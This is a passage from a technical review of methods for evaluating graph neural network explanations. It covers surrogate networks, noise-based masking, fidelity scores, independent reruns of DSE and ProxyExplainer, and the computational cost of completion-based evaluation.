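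2. Copy every training graph, giving the kept edges high random weights and the others low ones.
3. Train a surrogate on the original and the weighted graphs, then return to step 1 with the surrogate as the current network.

The edge weights come from two normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means that differ by $\Delta\mu$. The standard deviation is chosen so that a weight from the lower distribution exceeds one from the higher distribution once in a thousand draws. For $\Delta\mu=0.4$, the standard deviation is 0.09, the lower mean is between 0.18 and 0.42, and the higher mean is between 0.58 and 0.82.

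If the surrogate's gains came simply from its familiarity with fractional weights, training on any such weights should help. Chen, Ni and colleagues tried giving each edge a random weight between 0 and 1, regardless of its rank. The AUC of PGExplainer was then slightly lower than with the original GCN, and much lower than with ranked weights on the mutagenicity data:

| | Original GCN | Random weights | Weights that follow the ranking |
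|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 0.672 | 0.631 | 0.758 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.533 | 0.513 | 0.774 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.802 |

Random weights may have been too disruptive. But the surrogate may also gain because its training emphasises the edges the explainer has already chosen. It would then learn to rely on those edges more than the original GNN does, and the higher AUC would not be evidence that removing the soft-mask error improved the explanation of the original GNN.

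Chen, Ni and colleagues prove that both networks share an explanation if both are close to the best possible accuracy and the task has a single valid explanation that stays the same when the surrounding graph grows. A dataset in which chlorine and the amino group always occur together violates the uniqueness condition. The accuracy condition also looks doubtful in their experiments. On the fluoride data, a fixed chemical rule determines the label, so near-perfect accuracy should be possible, but both networks classified only 75% of test graphs correctly.

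Direct comparisons of the two networks give moderate support:

| | BA-2motifs | Mutagenicity | Fluoride and carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction | 93.5% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| Expected if their errors were independent | 87.0% | 65.5% | 62.6% |
| Overlap between their top-ranked edges | 89.7% | 76.8% | 84.4% |

The agreement is only about halfway between the level expected from independent errors and perfect agreement, perhaps partly because the surrogate is trained on the true labels. Frye and colleagues trained their substitute model on the original model's outputs, which also trains it to reproduce the original's mistakes.

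### Noise instead of zeros

A mask can also leave the graph and the trained weights alone and change only the messages. Luo, Yin and colleagues found that masks shrink these messages, and they propose replacing what a mask removes with noise. For a message $m$ and a gate $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the GNN receives

$$\tilde m=\sqrt{\rho}\;m+\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ points in a random direction and has the same length as $m$. At $\rho=1$ the message is intact, and at $\rho=0$ it is pure noise. Expanding the squared length gives

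$$\lVert\tilde m\rVert^2=\rho\lVert m\rVert^2+(1-\rho)\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2+2\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}\;m^\top\epsilon$$

Since $\epsilon$ is as long as $m$, the first two terms add up to $\lVert m\rVert^2$. The last term averages to zero because every direction of $\epsilon$ is as likely as its opposite, so the expected squared length is unchanged. For example, $m=(3,4)$ has a squared length of 25. With $\rho=0.36$ and $\epsilon=(5,0)$, the result is (5.8, 2.4), which has a squared length of 39.4. With $\epsilon=(-5,0)$, the result is (−2.2, 2.4), which has a squared length of 10.6. The two squared lengths average 25. An ordinary mask with a weight of 0.36 would reduce the squared length to 3.2.

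A random message can have the same length as a real one and still be unrealistic. If carbon is (1,0,0), nitrogen (0,1,0) and oxygen (0,0,1), a random message of length 1 might be (0.60, −0.64, 0.48), which no atom could send. The noise can also make sums smaller. Two carbon neighbours send a ring atom a total of (2,0,0), which has a squared length of 4. The sum of two independent random messages of length 1 has an expected squared length of only 2, because they rarely point the same way. A GIN adds up the messages from each node's neighbours, so its node vectors can still shrink.

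When the true explanation was kept, noise left the GNN's internal vector for the graph 70.9% closer to the original than zeros did on the two ring tasks, but only 12% closer on average on the other four. The 78.8% reduction in lost log-probability for predictions also came only from the ring tasks.

Luo, Yin and colleagues built an explainer, NICE, on this kind of noise. It learns a gate for each edge by minimising

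$$\mathbb E_\epsilon[d]+0.1\,\mathrm{Std}_\epsilon[d]+\lambda\lVert\rho\rVert_1$$

where $d$ is the drop in the log-probability of the original class, counted as zero if the probability rises. The last term penalises open gates, so NICE restores only the messages that the prediction needs. It then opens the gates gradually from zero to their learned values and credits each edge with its share of the improvement.

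NICE had the highest AUC on all eight tasks in the paper. Its lead over the next best explainer was 0.134 for detecting large rings and 0.077 for counting rings, but only 0.015 to 0.039 on the four tasks where noise had not helped predictions overall. This pattern fits the idea that stable message size helps mainly with rings. But NICE also differs from the other explainers in how it learns and scores edges, so noise alone may not explain its lead.

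### Scoring explanations by how well a new network generalises

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* uses distribution shift as the test itself. If an explanation identifies the real cause of a label, a network that relies on it should still work when other features of the data change. The paper sorts each dataset by a property such as molecular weight and divides it into four parts. It trains an ordinary GNN on one part and collects an explainer's output. It then trains a second GNN on the same part, with a penalty for responding to nodes outside the explanation:

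$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_{v}\Big(a_v\sum_c\nabla_v\log\hat y_c\Big)^2$$

Here $a_v$ is 1 for the nodes to ignore and 0 for the others. The gradient measures how strongly the predicted probability of class $c$ depends on node $v$. The explanation-generalisation score is the percentage by which the second GNN's accuracy on the other parts of the dataset exceeds the first's. If the first GNN's accuracy is 0.70 and the second's is 0.735, the score is 5%.

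In the paper's main results, ground-truth explanations had positive scores in all 32 settings, from 0.01% to 10.58%. But each score is the largest gain across the three parts left out of training. If each gain were equally likely to be positive or negative, the largest of three would be positive seven times out of eight. With a GIN on the fluoride data, two of the four scores were negative even though each was the largest of three gains.

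An explainer's score also depends on how its output is processed. The paper extracts the most common connected pattern from that output and marks every match in the dataset as important. In graphs with planted triangles, this pattern was often a path of three nodes, which matches almost everywhere. The penalty then had no nodes to act on, so the second GNN trained exactly like the first and the explainer scored zero. This zero results from the matching procedure and is little evidence of the explanation's quality.

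By design, the score measures whether an explanation captures a cause in the data, which can conflict with faithfulness to the GNN. If a GNN wrongly relied on chlorine, an explainer that correctly identified this would get a low score, because chlorine does not predict the label in molecules without an amino group. An explainer that identified the amino group instead would score well, even though it misdescribed the GNN.

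### What each method keeps fixed

These methods differ in which network they run and on which graphs, as does completion:

| | Network | Input | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAR, SimOAR and robust fidelity | Original | Original graph with a few edges missing | The GNN tolerates light damage |
| GInX-Eval | Fine-tuned on each explainer's deletions | Graphs without the top-ranked edges | Nothing left in the graph can replace the deleted evidence |
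| F-Fidelity | Fine-tuned once on random masks | Partly masked inputs | Fine-tuning does not change which evidence matters |
| Surrogate training | Retrained on weighted graphs | Graphs with fractional edges | The surrogate and the original share an explanation |
| Noise corruption | Original weights | Original graph with some random messages | Noise removes evidence without causing other errors |
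| Generalisation score | New | Intact graphs from another part of the data | A good explanation is a cause of the label |
| Completion | Original | New graphs containing the explanation | The generator adds no evidence of its own |

SimOAR and robust fidelity are the strongest alternatives to completion for judging whether an explanation is faithful to a particular GNN. They run the original network, need no generator and cannot introduce an amino group that was not already there. Completion is worth the extra work only if it provides something they cannot. At the default settings, robust fidelity minus leaves about 90% of the complement in place, so it can show that the nitro group supports the prediction in this particular molecule, but not whether it would do so if attached to a chain instead of a ring.

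## How completions have been tested and what they cost

Papers on completion support their methods with realism statistics, agreement with ground-truth explanations, fidelity and human judgement. None of these directly measures whether completion gives a better account of what the GNN uses. Few groups have rerun another group's method, and their results were much weaker than those in the original papers.

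### Realism statistics

The usual MMD figures compare node degrees, clustering and the spectrum. All three are computed from the adjacency matrix alone, so they don't depend on which atom sits at which node. Swapping the labels of the nitrogen and one oxygen in the nitro molecule would give that oxygen three neighbours (the ring carbon, the nitrogen and the other oxygen), which breaks the valence rules, but it would leave the adjacency matrix unchanged. If every molecule in a dataset were altered this way, the MMD between the altered and original datasets would still be zero.

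Clustering has another weakness with molecules. It depends on triangles, and few molecules contain a ring of three atoms. The statistic is therefore close to zero for real molecules, fragments and most generated graphs, realistic or not.

An MMD comparison can also measure much the same thing that a method was trained to do. ProxyExplainer's generator is trained to reproduce the edges of each original graph, so when Chen and colleagues compare proxies with originals by MMD, a low value mostly shows that the training worked. The bare explanations in the same comparison were not optimized for this. A more independent test would use a property that is not in the loss, such as the share of molecules that obey valence rules, which Bechtoldt and Bender checked for counterfactuals.

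Fang and colleagues use a VGAE's reconstruction loss to judge how realistic individual graphs are. In their examples, molecules with a broken carbon ring correctly received low weights, but a handful of examples does not show how often the weights are wrong.

Even a perfect measure of realism would miss the chlorine problem, because a molecule with both chlorine and an amino group is entirely realistic.

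### Agreement with ground-truth explanations

AUC and recall show whether an explainer finds the motif that determines the label, but not whether the GNN uses that motif. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied self-explainable GNNs, in which an extractor selects part of the graph as the explanation and a classifier makes a prediction from that part. They trained such networks to select parts very close to the human-defined ground truth, which would have scored well on agreement, while also relying on attributes that the selected parts did not contain.

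An explainer applied to an already trained GNN can also produce explanations that match the ground truth but are wrong about the network, if the GNN relies on a correlated feature such as chlorine. This can happen even though the explainer is not rewarded for misleading explanations in the same way.

Research on evaluation scores has the same problem. Fang and colleagues judge a score by how well it agrees with recall, which is a fair test only if the GNN relies on the ground-truth edges. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues point out that researchers have validated faithfulness scores either this way or with progressively randomised explanations, and that neither method tests whether a score rejects explanations known to be unfaithful.

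### Fidelity

Fidelity is measured by running the GNN itself, so it requires no assumption about which motif the network should use. But most published fidelity figures come from graphs with missing pieces. An overview by Proszewska and Siddharth lists 16 earlier works that tested whether explanations are sufficient for the prediction, and 14 of them did not account for distribution shift. D4Explainer is among the 14, although it is designed to produce in-distribution explanations.

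Fidelity can also rank explainers differently from AUC. On BA-2motifs, Chen and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.906 for MixupExplainer and 0.714 for Grad-CAM, yet Grad-CAM had a slightly better robust fidelity minus, at 0.107 against 0.112 (lower is better). MixupExplainer's large lead in AUC may not appear in the fidelity scores because the GCN needs only part of the motif, or because deleting a tenth of the remaining edges affects the GCN too little to separate the explainers.

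Results also depend on whether the evaluator measures the logit, which is the raw class score before the network converts it to a probability, or the probability itself. Di Mauro and colleagues removed the edges that GNNExplainer ranked highest for a GCN on BA-2motifs, using both deletion and message suppression. Suppression had the larger effect on the logit, while deletion had the larger effect on the probability. The rankings and the network were the same in both comparisons. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, likewise found that faithfulness measures are not interchangeable, because an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

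The safest way to measure a completion method's fidelity is without the generator that the explainer trained with. Tests on images and text favoured explainers that filled in masked inputs the same way the test did. Chen and colleagues avoided this bias by using robust fidelity. ProxyExplainer's lead was far smaller on that measure than in AUC.

### Explanations that encode the answer

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues also built a test for the scores themselves. In one of their datasets, RBGV, each graph contains red and blue nodes connected at random and is labeled by whether it has more blue nodes than red. Each graph also contains one green and one violet node, both without edges. These two nodes carry no information about the label because every graph has them.

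A self-explainable GNN can use a green or violet node as its explanation even when the correct label depends on whether red or blue nodes are in the majority. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then passes the classifier the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise. The classifier predicts the label from that node's colour. The network's predictions are always right, but its explanations never include the nodes it counted.

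Azzolin, Teso and colleagues produced such explanations deliberately by adding a loss that pushes the extractor towards chosen irrelevant nodes. They tested this on three types of self-explainable GNN and four datasets. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the extractor learned to return the chosen nodes almost perfectly, mostly with little or no drop in accuracy. On MUTAG, one network's accuracy fell only from 80.6% to 79.6%. They also found that such explanations can arise in ordinary training.

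They then checked how often different scores rejected these explanations. The ranges in the table cover the three types of network. SST2P consists of film reviews, each with a comma and a full stop added as isolated nodes.

| | RBGV | MNIST superpixels | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity minus | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Fidelity plus | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| Robust fidelity minus | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
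| Complement from another graph | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| EST (their new score) | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

Fidelity minus fails on RBGV because it runs the network on the green node alone. The extractor can then only return that node, so the classifier gives the same answer as before and the explanation looks sufficient. Robust fidelity minus fails because it deletes only edges, while the label depends on the number of nodes of each colour. SimOAR, which also deletes only edges, should fail in the same way. Both edge-deleting scores are therefore unreliable when a GNN relies on nodes instead of connections, as it may when the nodes are the words of a review.

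Taking the complement from another graph (the partner), which resembles how MixupExplainer builds completions, exposed nearly all the bad explanations on MNIST superpixels and MUTAG but almost none on RBGV. A likely reason is that the partner's complement lacks the partner's own explanation. For example, if the original graph has a red majority and the partner a blue one, the partner's explanation is its violet node, so its complement contains red nodes, blue nodes and a green node. The mixed graph then has two green nodes, one from each graph, and no violet node. The extractor may detect the blue majority but has no violet node to signal it with. The comma and full stop in SST2P could cause the same failure.

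A good conditional generator should do better here. If it kept the green node and drew the rest of the graph from the real distribution, every completion would include a violet node, and about half would have a blue majority if the classes are balanced. The network's output would change for that half, showing that the green node is not enough to determine the output. The comparison did not test this prediction because it included no learned generator.

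The benchmark covers only self-explainable GNNs, in which the explanation can carry a hidden signal to the classifier. GNNExplainer and ProxyExplainer explain a network that was trained without their output, so they cannot fail in exactly this way, but the evidence for them comes from the same scores.

### Human judgement

Fang and colleagues asked 100 volunteers to compare explanations of handwritten digits. Each volunteer saw five digits with the class that the GNN had predicted, and ranked five randomly chosen subgraphs of each digit by how well they explained the prediction. Fang and colleagues say that OAR and SimOAR agreed best with the volunteers, but they show only some of the cases and give no overall figure.

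The volunteers could judge which fragment looked most like a "7", but not whether the GNN had used the stroke or the empty space beside it. Wu and colleagues' study with film reviews and Cohen and colleagues' study with photographs have the same limitation. A more relevant test would show people an explanation and ask them to predict how the GNN responds to a change in the graph, because researchers could check those predictions against the GNN's output.

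### Another group's test of DSE

Wu and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.943 between DSE and the ground truth on both TR3 and MNIST superpixels. Fang and colleagues later ran the published DSE code with the settings from the paper and got much weaker agreement.

The published "Kendall correlations" are actually the share of pairs of explainers that a score puts in the same order as recall, so chance level is 0.5, not zero as on the usual scale from −1 to 1. The results for BA3, a synthetic dataset with three motifs, make this clear. ReFine is an explainer that first learns patterns for whole classes and then adapts them to each graph.

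| | Recall | Removal-based score | DSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 88.1 | 35.4 | 43.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.5 | 37.7 | 41.4 |
| GNNExplainer | 76.8 | 43.3 | 22.3 |
| ReFine | 72.9 | 41.2 | 29.3 |
| PGExplainer | 65.3 | 29.3 | 37.9 |
| CXPlain | 54.8 | 27.8 | 24.6 |

Six explainers form 15 pairs. DSE wrongly puts GNNExplainer below ReFine, PGExplainer and CXPlain, and it puts ReFine below PGExplainer. The other 11 pairs agree with recall, and 11/15 is 0.73, the published value. An ordinary Kendall correlation would be $(11-4)/15=0.47$. (The printed formula divides by 21 instead of 15, which would cap the statistic at 0.71 and make OAR's published 1.00 impossible.)

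The published figure for removal is also 0.73, but the paper gets it by mistakenly ranking SA above Grad-CAM, which has the higher removal-based score. Counting from the scores gives 10 agreeing pairs, or 0.67. The ranks for MNIST superpixels contain similar errors. The table gives the published value and then the value recomputed from the scores.

| | Removal | DSE | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
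| BA3 | 0.73 → 0.67 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.93 → 0.93 |
| TR3 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.86 → 0.87 |
| MNIST superpixels | 0.33 → 0.27 | 0.20 → 0.27 | 0.93 → 0.87 | 0.93 → 1.00 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 0.80 |
| Agreeing pairs, recomputed | 35 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 57 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

DSE and removal are nearly tied, and neither clearly agrees with recall on more than the 30 pairs expected by chance. A random ranking of six explainers agrees with recall on at least 11 of 15 pairs about 14% of the time, so DSE's best results here are weak evidence. OAR and SimOAR did far better.

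Wu and colleagues' correlation of 0.943 corresponds to 14 agreeing pairs of explainers out of 15, compared with 11 on TR3 and 4 on MNIST superpixels in the later test. The two studies share only four of their six explainers, and each group trained its own GNNs. But GNNExplainer, which appears in both, matched the digit best on MNIST superpixels each time, while DSE ranked it first in the original study and last in the later one. The original DSE scores on this dataset were so close that a different GNN or a newly trained generator could easily have changed their order.

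DSE did somewhat better when Fang and colleagues scored individual explanations instead of explainers' averages. It agreed with recall more closely than removal did in six of eight settings, by at most 0.09. OAR and SimOAR agreed with recall more closely than either in all eight. The absolute values are hard to interpret because the formula counts two explanations with equal recall as a disagreement unless their scores are also equal, which puts chance level below 0.5.

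An explainer tends to return similar shapes each time, so Fang and colleagues also sampled connected subgraphs at random, fixing their size and the number of ground-truth edges in each. The scores from OAR and SimOAR rose as the subgraphs contained more of the true motif. The scores from removal and DSE tended to fall as more of the motif was added to subgraphs that already contained most of it. This test does not depend on the choice of explainer, but it still assumes that the GNN uses the motif.

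GEF, another score that deletes the complement, matched or beat DSE on all four datasets without generating a completion, which suggests that completion was not the decisive factor. In Fang and colleagues' appendix, GEF agreed with recall on 93% of the pairs on MNIST superpixels, 80% on mutagenicity, and 73% on both TR3 and BA3.

### ProxyExplainer and D4Explainer rerun

Luo, Yin and colleagues ran ProxyExplainer and D4Explainer as baselines for their own explainer, NICE. The table compares their AUCs for ProxyExplainer and PGExplainer with the original ones.

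| | ProxyExplainer, original | PGExplainer, original | ProxyExplainer, rerun | PGExplainer, rerun | D4Explainer, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.977 | 0.832 | 0.664 | 0.856 | 0.654 |
| Benzene | 0.845 | 0.793 | 0.654 | 0.764 | 0.714 |
| Alkane and carbonyl | 0.934 | 0.660 | 0.605 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 0.758 | 0.702 | 0.656 | 0.835 | 0.577 |

ProxyExplainer went from beating PGExplainer on all four datasets to losing to it on all four. PGExplainer's results on mutagenicity and Benzene hardly changed, so most of the reversal on those two datasets must come from something specific to ProxyExplainer.

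The most obvious difference is the network, which was a GCN for the original figures and a GIN for the rerun. Chen and colleagues also tested a GIN in their appendix, but only on the two carbonyl datasets and two synthetic ones. With that GIN, ProxyExplainer beat the best other method by 2.9% on the alkane data and 7.9% on the fluoride data. Switching to a GIN therefore cannot by itself explain why ProxyExplainer fell behind PGExplainer in the rerun, by 0.235 on the alkane data and 0.179 on the fluoride data. The appendix has no GIN results for mutagenicity or Benzene, so the network could still be the cause there.

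Some of the datasets also differ. Luo, Yin and colleagues describe the mutagenicity dataset as 4,337 molecules but list 1,768 in their statistics. Their GIN classified these perfectly, while Chen and colleagues' GCN reached 80.4% on the full set. The smaller version probably contains mainly molecules whose label follows from the nitro and amino groups. That should make the reference explanation more reliable, so the difference in data does not obviously account for a lower AUC. The alkane dataset also shrank, from 4,326 molecules to 1,125. The benzene and fluoride datasets have the same number of molecules in both papers. The order of the two explainers still reversed on the fluoride data, which offer the cleanest comparison because the type of network also matches.

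The two papers also seem to calculate AUC differently. Chen and colleagues use the explainer's full ranking of the edges. Luo, Yin and colleagues keep the top 30% of edges, and their figures suggest that they computed most AUCs after this cut. Take 1,000 edges from the alkane data. ProxyExplainer keeps 300, and its precision of 8.45% means that about 25 of them are true. Its recall is 50%, so there are about 51 true edges in total and 949 false ones, of which it keeps 275. For a yes-or-no selection, the AUC is the average of recall and the share of false edges left out:

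$$\tfrac12\Big(0.500+\big(1-\tfrac{275}{949}\big)\Big)=0.605$$

This is exactly the published value, and the same calculation reproduces PGExplainer's 0.840. Under this method, even an explainer that ranked every true edge first would reach only about 0.87 on the alkane data, because it would still have to keep about 250 false edges. ProxyExplainer therefore could not have matched its original 0.934, and part of the drop comes from the measure. The measure does not explain the reversal, because the same limit applied to both explainers.

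A few entries do not fit this calculation. ProxyExplainer's best AUC in the rerun was 0.764, for detecting a chemical group called indole, where its recall was 0.386. To get both figures, it would have to leave out more than 100% of the false edges. Its precision and recall imply an AUC of about 0.56, so the 0.764 may be a misprint. NICE's own AUC of 0.832 for counting rings would also require leaving out more than 100% of the false edges. These values either come from full rankings or contain errors, and both possibilities weaken comparisons within the paper.

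Tuning is another possible cause. ProxyExplainer's results depend on settings such as the size of the node vectors and the weight on the KL term, and Luo, Yin and colleagues do not report how they tuned the baselines. In their rerun, ProxyExplainer's AUC on these four datasets varied by less than 0.0001 across five random seeds, whereas Chen and colleagues saw standard deviations of 0.005 to 0.068. Training involves random edge draws and random proxies, so retraining should produce some variation. The rerun probably trained the explainer once and reused it, so a single bad training run could explain a low score.

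D4Explainer looks for edges whose change flips the prediction and does not try to recover a whole motif, so its results need to be read differently. Its AUC was close to PGExplainer's on the alkane data and not far above chance on the fluoride data. On Benzene it found 97% of the ring bonds, more than any other method. But its precision was only 0.47, so it must have marked over half of all bonds, and the high recall is weak evidence that it can pick out the rings.

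The rerun shows that ProxyExplainer's advantage can disappear when another group runs the method, though it does not prove that the original results were wrong. Users without ground truth would have no easy way to notice the loss. There is little other independent evidence. ProxyExplainer and MixupExplainer come from overlapping groups of researchers, and when Chen, He and colleagues ran ProxyExplainer to compare it with ICExplainer, they used a counterfactual test that ProxyExplainer was not designed for. Running the released ProxyExplainer code on one shared GIN, with full rankings and several retrained explainers, would settle most of these questions.

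### Time per graph

Fang and colleagues timed four scores on the same machine and averaged over each test set. The figures are in milliseconds per graph.

| | Removal | DSE | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 | 0.11 | 1.73 | 1.16 | 0.84 |
| TR3 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| MNIST superpixels | 0.15 | 2.12 | 1.77 | 1.03 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.13 | 1.88 | 1.78 | 0.96 |

DSE takes 14 to 16 times as long as removal, and SimOAR takes about 7 times as long, but all three are fast. DSE would take about 8 seconds to score one explanation for each of the 4,337 molecules in the mutagenicity data.

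The table appears to leave out the time for training a generator. Fang and colleagues say elsewhere that training the VGAE took 93.7% of OAR's running time on MNIST superpixels. If the 1.77 milliseconds included this training, evaluation would take only 0.11 milliseconds, far less than SimOAR's 1.03, although SimOAR performs the same steps without the VGAE. If the 93.7% refers to the same run, OAR's total time is about $1.77/0.063=28$ milliseconds per graph. But the training happens only once per dataset, and spreading it over six explainers would bring the total to about 6 milliseconds per explanation. DSE also has to train its generator, including a discriminator, and the table gives no figure for that.

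### How the cost grows

The time for a full evaluation is roughly

$$T_{\text{train}}+N\,E\,K\,\big(L\,t_{\text{gen}}+t_{\text{GNN}}\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of graphs, $E$ the number of explainers and $K$ the number of completions per explanation. $L$ is the number of times the generator runs for each completion, which is one for a VGAE and the number of denoising steps for a diffusion model. The last two symbols are the times for one run of the generator and one run of the GNN.

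Suppose an evaluator compares six explainers on 1,000 molecules, and one run of the generator takes as long as one run of the GNN. A GNN run takes 0.13 milliseconds, as in the removal column for mutagenicity. In the earlier example, it took about 170 completions to reduce the standard error for one explanation to 0.01.

| | 5 completions each | 170 completions each |
|---|---|---|
| GNN runs | 30,000 | 1,020,000 |
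| Random edge deletion, no generator | 4 seconds | 2.2 minutes |
| VGAE | 8 seconds | 4.4 minutes |
| Diffusion, 32 steps | 2.1 minutes | 73 minutes |
| Diffusion, 1,000 steps | 65 minutes | 37 hours |

Plain removal would need 6,000 runs, which would take less than a second. All of these times exclude training. If the diffusion network is slower than the GNN, the times in the last two rows would increase in proportion.

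The number of completions needed depends on the question. To rank explainers, an evaluator needs only an accurate average score for each explainer. If the outputs for each explanation have a standard deviation of 0.129, as in the earlier example, five completions for each of 1,000 molecules give an average with a sampling error of $0.129/\sqrt{5000}=0.002$. A chemist deciding whether to trust the explanation for one molecule can't average over other molecules and needs the 170 completions, which take about 0.7 seconds with 32 diffusion steps.

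Graph size matters more for generators than for GNNs. A GNN passes messages only along existing edges, while a VGAE's decoder assigns a probability to every pair of nodes. A molecule with 30 atoms and 31 bonds has 435 pairs, and an MNIST superpixel graph with 75 nodes has 2,775. A bank's network of 100,000 accounts has about 5 billion pairs, and storing their probabilities at four bytes each would take 20 gigabytes. ProxyExplainer decodes two matrices of these probabilities for every proxy, one for the explanation and one for the complement. For a prediction about one account, the evaluator can restrict the generator to accounts within a few steps of it, but a well-connected account may still have thousands of neighbours.

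Using completions to train an explainer adds computation during training. If ProxyExplainer updates its explainer only every fifth epoch, training the explainer for 100 passes through the data requires 500 passes for the generator. Once training ends, explaining a new molecule should take about as long as with PGExplainer. NICE uses noise instead of completions and trains no generator, but with its default settings it runs the GNN 256 times for each new explanation (16 noise samples at each of 16 integration steps) and also computes gradients.
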